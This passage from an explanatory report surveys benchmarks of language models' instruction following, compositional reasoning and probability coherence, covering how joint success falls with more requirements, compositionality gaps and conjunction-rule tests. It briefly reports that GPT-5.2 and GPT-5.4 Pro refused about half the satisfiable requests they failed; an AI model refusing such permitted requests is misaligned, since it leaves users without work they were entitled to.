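*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) reports a larger test on newer models. The test covered 15 models and 36 types of requirement, with 1 to 12 requirements per request. Programs graded all 369,753 outcomes. The models included GPT-5.5, Claude 4.7 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and several older and open models.

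Averaged over the models, the share of requirements satisfied falls smoothly with the number k in the request:

share satisfied = 72.0% × 0.922^(k − 1)

Each added requirement reduces the rate at which models satisfy all the requirements to 92.2% of its previous value. Vasileva fitted this curve to requests with one to eight requirements, and it predicted the rates for nine to twelve with an average error of 0.2 percentage points.

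Adding requirements lowers compliance with some requirements more than others. Models produced an exact number of sentences 100% of the time when that was the only requirement, but 54% of the time when averaged over all the numbers of requirements tested. For avoiding a particular word, the figures were 98% and 90%. To produce an exact number of sentences, a model has to keep count across the whole response, which it doesn't have to do to avoid a word.

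Vasileva concludes that failures on different requirements are nearly independent. For each of 601 pairs of requirement types, Vasileva computed the correlation between failures separately for each model, then took the median across models. These medians averaged 0.067, and more than half were within 0.05 of zero.

The strongest correlations are between requirements that depend on the same feature of the text. In an acrostic, the first letters of the sentences spell a word, so a five-letter word needs five sentences. A response with four sentences fails both the acrostic and any requirement for exactly five sentences, and the correlation between acrostic and sentence-count requirements was 0.50. Two requirements about the numbers in a text had a correlation of 0.49 for a similar reason. Vasileva attributes these correlations to the shared feature, not to one requirement interfering with another.

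Multiplying the success rates for individual requirements underestimates how often models satisfy all of them, even though the correlation of 0.067 is close to zero. When given eight requirements, models satisfied 40.7% of the individual requirements. Multiplying that rate across all eight gives a joint success rate under 0.1%, but models satisfied all eight 5.7% of the time, more than 70 times as often.

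#### How pooling models can create the gap

A gap like this can appear even if each model's failures are independent. Suppose there are two models, a strong one that meets each requirement with probability 76% and a weak one that does so with probability 5%.

| | Rate per requirement | All eight, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 76% | 11.1% |
| Weak model | 5% | about 0% |
| Average of the two models | 40.5% | 5.6% |
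| Eighth power of the average rate | 40.5% | 0.07% |

The bottom two rows start from the same 40.5%, but their results differ by a factor of about 80. The strong model produces all of the complete successes, and averaging the rates first hides its contribution. The same arithmetic applied to the tidy and messy sales tables. In the pooled data, success on one requirement makes success on the next more likely only because it is evidence that the response came from the strong model.

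The remedy is to multiply the pass probabilities within each instruction before averaging over instructions. *ReFormBench* (2026) does this for 5,000 instructions with three requirements each, once with probabilities from three separate responses and once with probabilities from a single response to the combined instruction. Because both averages use products, the difference between them measures the load effect and excludes dependence.

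#### What pooling does not explain

The fifteen real models are closer together than the two in the toy example. Raising each model's own rate at eight requirements to the eighth power and averaging the results gives a prediction of about 1.5%. Pooling therefore explains the rise from under 0.1% to 1.5%, but not the remaining rise to 5.7%.

This is clearer at twelve requirements, where the best model, GPT-5.5, met 53.0% of individual requirements. Even if all fifteen models had done as well, they would have met all twelve requirements only about 0.05% of the time if successes were independent (0.53^12). The actual rate across the fifteen models was 1.4%.

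Two strong models, taken individually, also satisfied all their requirements at once more often than independence implies. GPT-5.5 satisfied all six at least half the time. Its average rate per requirement was 85.8%, which under independence gives 40% for all six, at least 10 points too low. Claude 4.7 Opus satisfied all five at least half the time, but the same calculation gives 33%, at least 17 points too low.

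Weak correlations can produce part of this because their effects add up over many requirements. The beta-binomial, a common model of correlated outcomes, lets the success rate vary from response to response. In this model, a correlation of 0.067 between every pair of requirements raises the chance of satisfying all eight, when each is satisfied 40.7% of the time, from 0.08% to about 0.5%. For GPT-5.5's six requirements, the same correlation raises the predicted chance of satisfying all six from 40% to 46%.

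Taking the median model for each pair also hides the many failures that are common in only a few models. Like the misread year in the sales request, each of the following failures can make several parts fail at once. Models had to put their final answer between two tags, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so only 47% of the time. Without the tags, the programs graded the whole output, including any working. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the satisfiable requests that they failed, and a refusal is unlikely to meet requirements such as a set number of sentences, a table or an acrostic.

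Some requests may also have been easier than others for a given model, which would raise joint success without one failure causing another. The published averages don't separate these causes. They do show that most pairs of requirements are nearly independent, but that this doesn't justify multiplying the success rates of eight or twelve requirements together.

Vasileva's paper also compares joint success with an independence baseline and calls the difference "synergy". It reports 26 points of synergy at a single requirement, but synergy requires at least two. The baseline uses each requirement's success rate averaged over loads from 1 to 12, which is far below what models achieve on one requirement. The 26 points therefore reflect the fall in success rates as load increases. Vasileva calls the result a base-rate artifact.

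The same baseline has the opposite fault at high loads, where the averaged rates are too high and inflate the product. Synergy shrinks to one point at twelve requirements, but that isn't good evidence that the failures have become independent, because joint success is only 1.4% and the gap could hardly have been much larger.

### Coding rules and conversations

Two other benchmarks suggest that the product can err in either direction, depending on the work. Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-IF*, gave 31 models coding problems with up to five rules about style, structure, documentation and error handling. Some problems were everyday programming tasks and others came from programming contests. Raising the success rate on one rule to the fifth power gives a rough prediction for all five:

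| Problems | Model | One rule | Fifth power | All five rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | Claude 4 Opus | 89% | 55% | 47% |
| Everyday | GPT-5 | 83% | 39% | 34% |
| Everyday | Kimi K2 | 85% | 44% | 30% |
| Contest | Claude 4 Opus | 79% | 30% | 35% |
| Contest | GPT-5 | 82% | 37% | 41% |
| Contest | Kimi K2 | 63% | 10% | 12% |

All seven models in the paper's main results did worse than the prediction on everyday tasks, by 8 points on average, and better on contest problems, by about 4. The prediction leaves out the load effect, which lowers scores, and positive dependence, which raises them. The load effect seems to be larger on everyday tasks, and dependence on contest problems. One guess is that contest code is more often so broken or incomplete that it violates several rules at once.

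The rules also made models worse at the main task. With five rules in the prompt, the share of programs that passed their tests fell by an average of about 6% in relative terms, although none of the rules was about what the program should do. For OpenAI's o4 mini on contest problems, the drop was 12%. A forecast that multiplies only the rates for the rules leaves out this loss. Similarly, a user who adds requirements for the chart's title, fonts and size to the sales request may make the totals slightly more likely to be wrong.

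When models received the rules one at a time and revised their code after each, they followed all the rules more often, by around 8 points on contest problems, but broke more working code. On everyday tasks with five rules, the relative loss in working programs rose from about 6% to about 9%.

*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, found no load effect. The benchmark spreads one to three format requirements over a conversation of four to ten turns and grades only the final response. The 14 models tested, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, met a lone requirement 33.4% of the time, and their average rate per requirement was no lower when there were two or three. The rate of meeting every requirement still fell, to 20.5% with two requirements and 12.5% with three.

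Those figures are well above what independent requirements would produce. The rate per requirement never exceeded 40.1%, so independence would give at most about 16% for two requirements and 6% for three. Pooling the models can't fully explain the gap, because it also appears in individual models. The Claude and open-weight models satisfied a single requirement given alone 16% to 41% of the time, and each satisfied three together about a third as often. If requirements were independent and equally hard, that fraction would be under 3% for a model at 16% and about 17% for a model at 41%.

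Task selection may partly explain both results. Xu and colleagues kept a task only if a strong model satisfied every requirement in at least one of eight attempts. A request with three requirements is less likely to pass this filter than a request with one, so the longer requests that remain probably have requirements that are easier or more compatible. The flat rate is therefore weak evidence that extra requirements don't make a request harder to satisfy.

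ComplexIF also includes tasks with looser requirements, such as keeping the persona of a tour guide, and uses language models to grade them. Models met 90.6% of these requirements but, on average, met every requirement in only about 65% of tasks. With an average of 6.8 requirements per task, that figure would be about 51% if the requirements were independent. Part of the gap arises because the tasks vary in length and the short ones are much easier to complete.

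These numbers vary by model. On ManyIFEval, the reasoning model o3-mini at its highest effort satisfied all ten instructions 78% of the time, compared with 21% for GPT-4o. The newest models in these tests date from the first half of 2026, and their successors may well handle six or ten requirements easily. The absolute rates will go out of date sooner than the finding that a model can satisfy a requirement much more often when it is given alone than when it is given with others.

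### Planning, rechecking and trying again

Reasoning before answering helps in every test that compares it directly. Raising o3-mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased its joint success on ten instructions from 53% to 78%. On ComplexIF's format requirements, turning reasoning on raised Qwen3.5 27B from 22.3% to 37.6%. That gain was larger than the gain from switching from a 4-billion-parameter model to the 27B model. Turning reasoning on also made the responses several times longer.

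Telling models to plan first did not consistently help them satisfy more requirements at once. Vasileva tested three models with a plan-first prompt and a prompt of the same length that didn't ask for a plan. The number of requirements at which joint success falls below half did not move in a consistent direction, and for GPT-5.5 it fell slightly. A larger output budget did help DeepSeek V4 Pro, which went from failing most requests at three requirements to failing most at five, without a planning prompt.

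Having each model check and revise its own answer in a second pass raised joint success by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had the least reliable first drafts, and by 3.7 points for GPT-5.5, but did not improve it for Claude 4.7 Opus.

Repeated attempts at the same request show a different kind of dependence. If a model satisfies every requirement with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, at least one of five attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^5. For the three models that Vasileva tested, this formula predicted gains of up to 51 to 54 points, but the largest actual gains were 22 to 24 points. The five responses almost always had different wording, but they tended to fail on the same requests. So failures on different requirements within one response can be only weakly related even though failures across several responses to the same request are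 strongly related.

*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with ten close variants of each request, such as "around 450 words" instead of "at least 400 words". GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original requests and passed all ten variants in about 78% of cases. If it had passed each variant independently at the 95.9% rate, it would have passed all ten only 66% of the time. Each variant got its own response, so most of the requirements did not compete with one another, but the successes still clustered by request.

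Retries also help users less than the gains suggest. Vasileva used programs to check the responses and counted a request as solved if any of the five passed. A user with five chart captions and no script has to check them by hand, and there may not be a good one.

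## When a model can do each part but not the combination

The requirements in those tests could be met separately. A caption can have 40 words whether or not it avoids "growth". In a Chain, the agent must also connect the parts. In the sales request, it must work out that the totals should come from the cleaned table, then use that table instead of the original export. A model that can do each part on its own may still fail to make that connection.

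Compositional generalization is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. *Grounding vs. Compositionality* (2026) defines it using training and test data in which the building blocks are equally common, but no combination in the test data appears in the training data. The sales request would be such a test for a model that had often removed duplicates and often computed totals, but never one after the other.

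### The combination factor

Suppose a question has two sub-questions, and a model answers each correctly 90% of the time. If the two are independent, it gets both right 81% of the time. Suppose also that when it has both right, it combines them correctly 85% of the time. Then:

P(everything right) = P(all parts right) × P(combined correctly, given all parts right) = 0.81 × 0.85 ≈ 0.69

The second factor, the combination factor, is one more conditional probability in the chain rule, for a step that a list of parts leaves out. Multiplying only the probabilities of the two parts gives 81%, which is 12 points too high. Positive dependence between the parts can't raise the result to 81%. Even if they always succeeded or failed together, the result would be 0.9 × 0.85 ≈ 0.77.

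The load effect differs from a failure to combine because it makes each part more likely to fail when the model handles the parts together. In practice the two are hard to separate, because researchers usually ask each sub-question in its own prompt. If the model answers a sub-question correctly there but gets it wrong while working on the whole question, the mistake looks like a failure to combine.

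### Three early results and what later models changed

Lake and Baroni's SCAN benchmark (2018) asks a network to turn simple commands, drawn from a vocabulary of about 20 words, into actions. For example, "turn left twice and jump" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP. According to *CompoST* (2025), the recurrent networks of the time succeeded only on commands very similar to their training data. Later systems reached near-perfect scores, but they needed extra training data or special architectures (*Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?*, 2025). Pretrained language models then made the benchmark easy. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) describes a prompting method that solved it with 14 worked examples by having the model solve simpler subproblems first.

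In 2023, Press and colleagues measured the compositionality gap, their term for how often a model gets a question wrong when it answers the sub-questions correctly. The gap is one minus the combination factor. Vasileva summarizes their result as a gap of about 40% regardless of model size, which means a combination factor of about 0.6.

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured the gap again on newer models. Their tasks included going from a book to its author's birth year and from a park to the capital of its country. These are the results over four tasks:

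| Model | Compositionality gap | Combination factor |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion parameters | 72% | 0.28 |
| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters | 39% | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 0.51 |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 18% | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 31% | 0.69 |

Larger models did better, but the gains shrank as size increased, and Llama 3 did not improve between its 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions. The reasoning models did better than non-reasoning models of the same generation. OpenAI's pair may differ in other ways, so reasoning may not explain the whole drop from 49% to 18%. The figures aren't directly comparable with the original 40%, because Khandelwal and Pavlick used bare input-output pairs, while Press and colleagues used full questions.

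Dziri and colleagues, also in 2023, found that accuracy falls exponentially as a task requires more sequential steps. That pattern alone doesn't show a failure to combine, since a constant success rate per step would produce the same curve. Accuracy still declines with length in newer models. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) saw accuracy fall much faster on sequences of operations than on single ones, although training on sequences raised it considerably.

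### Two documents in two languages

Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026), in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, put the necessary facts in the prompt so the model didn't have to remember them. One question asks what government post the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell* later held. One document identifies her as Shirley Temple, and another lists her posts, including chief of protocol. This is a two-hop question because the model must get from the film role to Temple, the middle entity, and then from Temple to the post. The questions and documents were in English, French, Russian, Arabic or Chinese. The researchers discarded every question the models could answer with a document missing.

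They also asked the two sub-questions separately. Gemma 3 27B answered both correctly for up to 18% of the two-hop questions it got wrong. That maximum came from questions where everything was in Chinese. When the documents were in different languages from the question, the share was between 5% and 11%. So mixing languages generally lowered scores, but mostly by making the model get a sub-question wrong.

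The 18% is a share of the wrong answers, whereas a compositionality gap is a share of the questions whose parts were both right. Converting the 18% to a compositionality gap requires the model's overall accuracy. In the all-Chinese setting, about 80% of the correct two-hop answers came with two correct sub-answers. If the model got half of all questions right, the combination factor would be 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.09) ≈ 0.82. If it got only 30% right, the factor would be about 0.66.

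Asking the model to think step by step only partly fixed its failures to combine answers. Giving it the sub-questions worked better. The model answered the first sub-question, then the second with the first answer filled in, and then the full question with both answers provided. On the questions where it had failed to combine the answers, this raised the average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, from 7.16 to 39.77 out of 100.

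The starting score is low partly because the researchers selected questions that the model had got wrong, and it might have answered some of them correctly with a different prompt anyway. The low final score is also surprising, because the answer to the second sub-question is the answer to the whole question, so the model only had to repeat it. Differences in wording may explain some of the shortfall. Meng and colleagues treat the method as a diagnostic rather than something to deploy, because it relies on sub-questions that a real user wouldn't provide. An agent would have to work out the right sub-questions itself.

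### Combining facts without writing anything down

Some tests make the model answer without writing out its reasoning, to see what it can combine internally. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, a January 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, includes a question about which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-hop questions right and 34% of three-hop ones. Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%.

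Smaller models struggle with very simple combinations. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models with between one and two billion parameters on 20 chains of two facts. The models missed only one individual fact in total, but each answered only 11 or 12 of the 20 combined questions correctly. They typically gave the middle entity instead of the final answer, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens and gave them a seven-sentence puzzle about who was born in the same year as whom. None did reliably better than guessing among three answers. The largest reached about 50%, but lost most of that advantage when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text.

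Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained a small transformer on invented facts, showing it every fact on its own but only some of them in two-hop questions as well. The model could later combine two facts it had never seen together if the second had been part of some two-hop training question. If the second fact had only appeared alone, the model failed, even after much longer training.

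A transformer processes its input in layers, and the lower layers found the middle entity in both cases, so the failure came later. When a fact appears alone, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only have to output it. The upper layers therefore never learn to look up that fact starting from a middle entity. When the researchers ran the same layers twice, so that the second pass could use the lookup learned in the first, the model succeeded on every kind of combination it had failed on before.

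A model that knows both facts can therefore still fail if it can recite one of them but can't build on it. A similar pattern appears in larger models. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) taught invented facts to models including GPT-4o. Without written reasoning, the models failed to combine two invented facts but could sometimes combine an invented fact with one they already knew, perhaps because the older fact had already appeared in many combinations. Research summarized in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) also suggests that the second hop is the bottleneck, since larger models get better at the first hop but hardly at the second.

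### Training on parts and training on wholes

Practising the parts of a task may not teach a model to combine them if combining is a separate skill. He et al. tested this with operations on data structures, such as inserting an item into a list. They trained one copy of a model on single operations and another on sequences, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results. Training on single operations carried over poorly to sequences, especially those that switched between inserting and deleting, while training on sequences improved performance on both sequences and single operations.

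The difference was largest on tasks where the model had to work along several branches and then merge the results. Every version was nearly perfect on the single operations in these tasks, but the version trained on single operations quickly fell to almost zero on the full task. This is partly because errors accumulate, and partly because a sequence produces intermediate states that practice on single operations never covered. A 95% success rate measured on ordinary inputs may therefore not apply halfway through a task.

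Most other experiments also suggest that a model needs some practice at combining skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning helped a model solve longer problems only if its earlier training had included two-part examples, even though the model already had the individual skills. The paper notes a conflicting 2025 result, in which reinforcement learning did teach a model to combine skills it had. *Composition-RL* (2026) found that training on two-part problems also helped with three-part ones. Training on combinations doesn't always teach the parts, however. In *Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning* (2025), models trained only on complex logical inferences did much worse on the simpler inferences within them.

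The software around a model can also do some of the combining. An ordinary agent program gives the model the whole history of the job at every step, so a longer job produces inputs unlike those in training. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) used a program that keeps long material outside the model in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*. The model writes code to divide the material, and fresh model calls handle the pieces, so each call gets a familiar kind of input even when the whole job is new. After training only on short tasks, this system did well on tasks 2 to 64 times longer, while the same model without the program improved less. The combination factor therefore depends on the model's tools as well as the model, and a figure measured without tools may be too low for an agent.

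### Right answers with a missing part

A model can also answer the whole question correctly without getting every part right. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues discuss a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may answer "United States" because her name and that country often appear together in its training data, or because the United States is a common answer. It doesn't need to know her birth year or who hosted the 1984 games. The researchers exclude questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

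Shortcuts add a second route to a correct answer. Let J be the chance that all parts are right, c the combination factor, and s the chance of a correct answer when some part is wrong. Then:

P(answer right) = J × c + (1 − J) × s

In the earlier example, with J = 0.81, c = 0.85 and s = 0.3, the answer is right about 75% of the time, but every part and the answer are all right only 69% of the time. When the parts are harder, the model can score higher on the whole question than on either part. If each part is right half the time, independently, J = 0.25, and with c = 0.85 and s = 0.4 the model answers the whole question correctly 51% of the time.

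This doesn't violate the upper Fréchet bound, because "the answer is right" is a different event from "every part is right". For the same reason, a model that gives the final answer a higher probability than one of its sub-answers isn't necessarily incoherent.

Meng and colleagues found that, for Chinese questions with documents in other languages, 33% of the correct two-hop answers came from questions where the model had missed the first sub-question but not the second. For English questions, the share was 12%. These answers were not simply lucky guesses, since the first document still contributed at least a third of the measured influence on the answer, and adding other documents on similar topics sharply lowered scores. The model seems to have used information that it couldn't produce when asked for it directly.

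Khandelwal and Pavlick found that models sometimes get from a film to its director's birth year with no detectable trace of the director. Whether a trace appeared was only weakly related to accuracy, so its absence does not prove that an answer is unreliable.

Checking each part matters more when people need the parts themselves. If the sales table contains no duplicates, an agent that skips the duplicate check will still produce correct totals. A grader who looks only at the chart will count that run as a success, and may then trust the agent with a table that does contain duplicates.

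### Does confidence fall when the combination is new?

A well-calibrated agent should be less confident about a new combination than a familiar one, even when the parts are equally easy. There is little direct evidence on whether models' confidence differs in this way. Most studies compare easy tasks with harder or less familiar ones, which mixes several causes of failure.

The closest test is *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026), which gave 16 models 112 tasks that each needed skills from two domains, such as arithmetic and logic, and asked for their confidence in a separate conversation. Every model was clearly overconfident on these tasks, with average confidence above 73% and accuracy below 54%. But the same models were also overconfident on single-domain questions, and the experiment doesn't compare familiar pairings with new ones.

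Wang's main measure is harder to interpret. It takes the gap between confidence and accuracy on each composite task and subtracts the same gap for one of the two domains. If the model attempts each task once, its accuracy on that task is either 0 or 1. A model that succeeds half the time and always states 50% would then be off by 0.5 on every task, despite being perfectly calibrated. This may account for much of the reported excess error, which ranges from 0.43 to 0.76. The plain comparison of average confidence with average accuracy avoids this flaw.

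*When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) infers confidence from behavior. Models searched for evidence in several rounds and decided when to stop, and the paper counted stopping with too little evidence as overconfidence. Several models did this more often as questions required more hops. The increase was largest for GPT-5, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed fairly stable. Models may also stop early out of a habit of saving effort, so early stopping is weaker evidence of confidence than a stated probability.

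Results are mixed for semantic parsing, the translation of ordinary language into programs. *Calibrated Interpretation* (Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme, 2022) took confidence from token probabilities and measured a request's unfamiliarity by how poorly a small language model predicted its text. On SMCalFlow, a set of requests to a digital assistant, accuracy and confidence both fell as requests became less familiar. On Spider, a set of database questions, accuracy fell somewhat while confidence rose. Spider's smaller training set didn't explain the poor calibration, because a model trained on equally little SMCalFlow data had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 2.4 points, compared with 7.6 on Spider.

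So the same kind of model can recognize unfamiliar requests in one setting and miss them in another. *Neural-Symbolic Inference for Robust Autoregressive Graph Parsing via Compositional Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) found that a parser's own uncertainty still helped detect its errors on text unlike its training data. But unfamiliar text may contain unfamiliar words, so neither study isolates new combinations of known parts.

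*Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2019) uses compound divergence, a measure of how much the combinations in a test set differ from those in training. Researchers can make it large while keeping the mix of individual parts almost the same, as *Inducing Transformer's Compositional Generalization Ability via Auxiliary Sequence Prediction Tasks* (2021) explains. On SCAN, compound divergence predicted accuracy well for all three architectures tested. A better experiment could use the same kind of test set and also ask models for their confidence.

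Nobody can be sure which combinations a large language model saw in its original training. The experimenters would therefore teach it invented operations, which would also rule out most shortcuts. They would give it equal practice on each operation but train it on only some of the pairs. They would then test it on trained and untrained pairs of equal length and ask how confident it is in each part and in the whole.

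Suppose each part succeeds 90% of the time, independently, and the combination factor is 0.95 for trained pairs and 0.70 for new ones. The model would complete 77% of the trained pairs and 57% of the new ones. If its confidence were 77% for both, that confidence would reflect the parts but not the novelty of the pair. If confidence fell to 57% for new pairs, the drop might reflect their novelty or just their difficulty. A third group, made up of trained pairs with less reliable parts, could separate these explanations if the pairs were chosen so that the model also completes 57% of them. If confidence fell for this group but stayed at 77% for the new pairs, it would reflect the difficulty of the parts but not the unfamiliarity of the combination.

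## Whether models' stated probabilities obey the conjunction rule

Under the conjunction rule, which is the upper Fréchet bound for two parts, P(A and B) can be no higher than either P(A) or P(B). For example, an agent that gives the sales chart an 80% chance of being right would break the rule if it gave the chart and the email a 90% chance of both being right. People often break this rule, and many of the tests for language models come from experiments on people.

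### How people judge combined events

In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman named Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared about discrimination and social justice. They asked people whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second option, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy.

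Ten years earlier, Maya Bar-Hillel had found a milder error, in which people overestimated the probability of a compound event without breaking the conjunction rule. They could bet on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red, or on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time. Most preferred the seven draws, although their chance is 0.9^7 ≈ 0.48. Someone who puts that chance at 60% has set it too high but still obeys the rule, because 60% is below the 90% chance of a single draw from the same bag. With a five-part sales request, this mistake is more likely than breaking the rule.

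Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, argue that people do follow probability theory, but with noisy memories. In their model, a person estimates a probability by counting remembered episodes, and misreads each episode with a small probability d. If the true proportion is P, the average estimate is:

(1 − 2d) × P + d

With d = 0.1, a true probability of 90% becomes 82% and a true probability of 20% becomes 26%. Random misreading therefore pulls the estimates toward 50% as well as scattering them.

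Noise can also produce the conjunction fallacy. If A rarely happens without B, P(A and B) is only slightly below P(A), and a few misread episodes can make the estimate for "A and B" the higher one. But if both estimates are equally noisy, the average estimate for "A and B" never exceeds the average estimate for A, so the fallacy should appear at most about half the time. The 85% rate in the Linda problem needs a further explanation, such as noisier recall of combined events.

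The best evidence for the noise account comes from the sum P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B), which must equal zero under probability theory. In the noise model, each estimate contains the same added d, and the sum adds two estimates and subtracts two, so the noise cancels. In two experiments, the sum calculated from people's estimates averaged close to zero, although the individual estimates were biased. Costello and Watts point out that if people used rules of thumb unrelated to probability theory, there would be no reason for the errors to cancel.

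The same formula implies that a mismatch between the estimate for a whole and the product of the estimates for its parts doesn't show which is wrong. Suppose five independent parts each have a 90% chance, so the whole has a 59% chance. With d = 0.1, the average estimates are 82% for each part and 57% for the whole. The estimate for the whole is nearly right and the estimates for the parts are too low, but multiplying the five part estimates gives 37%, which makes the estimate for the whole look 20 points too high.

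### Asking about the parts and the whole

To test a model, researchers ask for P(A), P(B given A) and P(A and B) in separate conversations, so that the model can't multiply numbers it has just written. The joint probability must not exceed the probability of either part, and it must equal P(A) × P(B given A). The second requirement is stricter. Suppose a model gives 90% to a correct export, 90% to removing the duplicates, and 90% to removing them given a correct export. Any joint probability up to 90% meets the first requirement, but only 81% meets the second.

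| Stated chance of both | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| 95% | It breaks the conjunction rule, because the export alone has 90% |
| 88% | It obeys the conjunction rule but is 7 points above the product |
| 81% | It is coherent, but 16 points too high if both succeed in only 65% of jobs |

A tester who never asks the conditional question can't detect the error in the second row, because 88% lies within the Fréchet bounds of 80% and 90%. Detecting the third error requires data on actual outcomes.

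In an early study, *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) tested whether language models show the human pattern of errors. They presented 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England in 2025, to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of LLaMA-2. They asked separately for the probability of each event, both, either, and one without the other, then combined the answers into sums that should equal zero under probability theory.

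Sums that add as many estimates as they subtract came out near zero, as they do for people, but sums with more additions than subtractions came out too high. For example, P(A) + P(B without A) − P(A or B) adds two estimates and subtracts one, so d is left over. Larger models deviated less, but none was coherent.

Zhu and Griffiths prefer an explanation in which the model acts as if it drew N samples of the event and mixed them with a prior belief centered on 50%. If β is the strength of the prior, the average estimate is:

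N / (N + 2β) × P + β / (N + 2β)

Setting d = β / (N + 2β) turns this into Costello and Watts's formula, so average answers can't distinguish the two accounts. The pattern is also weak evidence that a model reasons about probability at all, since a model that answered 50% to every question would show it too. Zhu and Griffiths make the same point about people.

### Betting against an incoherent forecaster

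One way to measure how serious a violation is is to treat the model's probabilities as prices and calculate how much a trader could win for certain. Economists call this guaranteed profit arbitrage, and *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) bases a test on it.

Suppose a model gives 90% to A, 90% to B given A, and 90% to "A and B". The conjunction rule holds, but the product is 81%. Contracts pay $1 if their event happens, and the model will buy or sell them at its stated probabilities. A conditional contract on B refunds its price if A fails. A trader makes three trades, with these results in cents:

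| Trade | Now | A and B happen | Only A happens | A fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell one contract on "A and B" | +90 | −100 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy one contract on B given A | −90 | +100 | 0 | +90 |
| Buy 0.9 of a contract on A | −81 | +90 | +90 | 0 |
| Total | −81 | +90 | +90 | +90 |

The trader pays 81 cents and gets back 90 cents whatever happens. The sure profit of 9 cents comes from the gap between the stated 90% and the product, 81%.

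Paleka and colleagues score the forecaster by the largest profit the trader can guarantee in a market where prices move as the trader buys, which limits the profit. This example scores about 0.017. They count a score of 0.01 or more as a failure, and giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite scores roughly 0.01. Errors near 0% and 100% count for more. Giving 89% to an event and 1% to its opposite scores about 0.057, although that total is also ten points from 100%.

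"Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters" applied ten checks, including the Fréchet bounds and the product rule for two and three events, to forecasters based on models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. More consistent forecasters generally had better Brier scores, and for some checks, including those on conditional probabilities, the correlation was above 0.9. This is useful because consistency can be measured years before the outcome is known. But the correlation doesn't show that making a model more consistent would make it more accurate, because it is across forecasters, and a stronger model may be better at both.

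### Newer models on familiar and altered problems

More recent models seldom break the conjunction rule outright when they state probabilities for one event at a time. Cho and Koshiyama (2026) tested five models on 50 conjunction items in *OptimismBench*. In English, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 never rated a conjunction as more probable than one of its parts. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 5% of the time and Mistral Large 10%. Across ten languages, Sonnet's rate averaged 0.5% and Haiku's 8.5%.

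These rates probably rest on very few comparisons. The paper's breakdown by language lists ten sets of questions, and every single-language rate is a multiple of 5%, which suggests about 20 comparisons per model. Zero violations in 20 comparisons would be unsurprising even if the true rate were 10%.

The same models failed other tests of coherence. In the main experiment, 16 models estimated the chance that something would succeed and, in a separate prompt, the chance that it would fail. The two answers should add up to 100%, but for 14 models the total was too high, by an average of 4 to 17 points. For Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 it was too low, by 5 and 8 points. The models had no such bias when the scenario stated the probability, such as a 25% acceptance rate, but an agent judging its own work seldom has such a figure to copy.

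Another test strengthened or weakened the evidence for an outcome step by step, which should have made the models' stated probabilities rise or fall accordingly. The five models changed their probabilities in the wrong direction in 28% to 33% of English comparisons. Passing the conjunction test is therefore weak evidence that a model's probabilities are coherent in general.

A different format produced far more conjunction errors. Jev, made by TypeSafe AI, returns a choice and a set of probabilities, rather than text, for other software to use. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) asked Jev whether a person was more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have that occupation and belong to an activist group. Jev was right in all 500 trials of the classic version of the problem but wrong in all 500 trials of an edited version, where its confidence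 averaged about 95%.

Those thousand answers cover only two problems, so the researchers wrote 30 more scenarios and posed each one 500 times. Jev was wrong in 54% of responses. It was always right on eleven scenarios and always wrong on nine. Accuracy was 52% when the conjunction was the second option and 40% when it was the first, and in two scenarios reversing the order switched accuracy between 0% and 100%.

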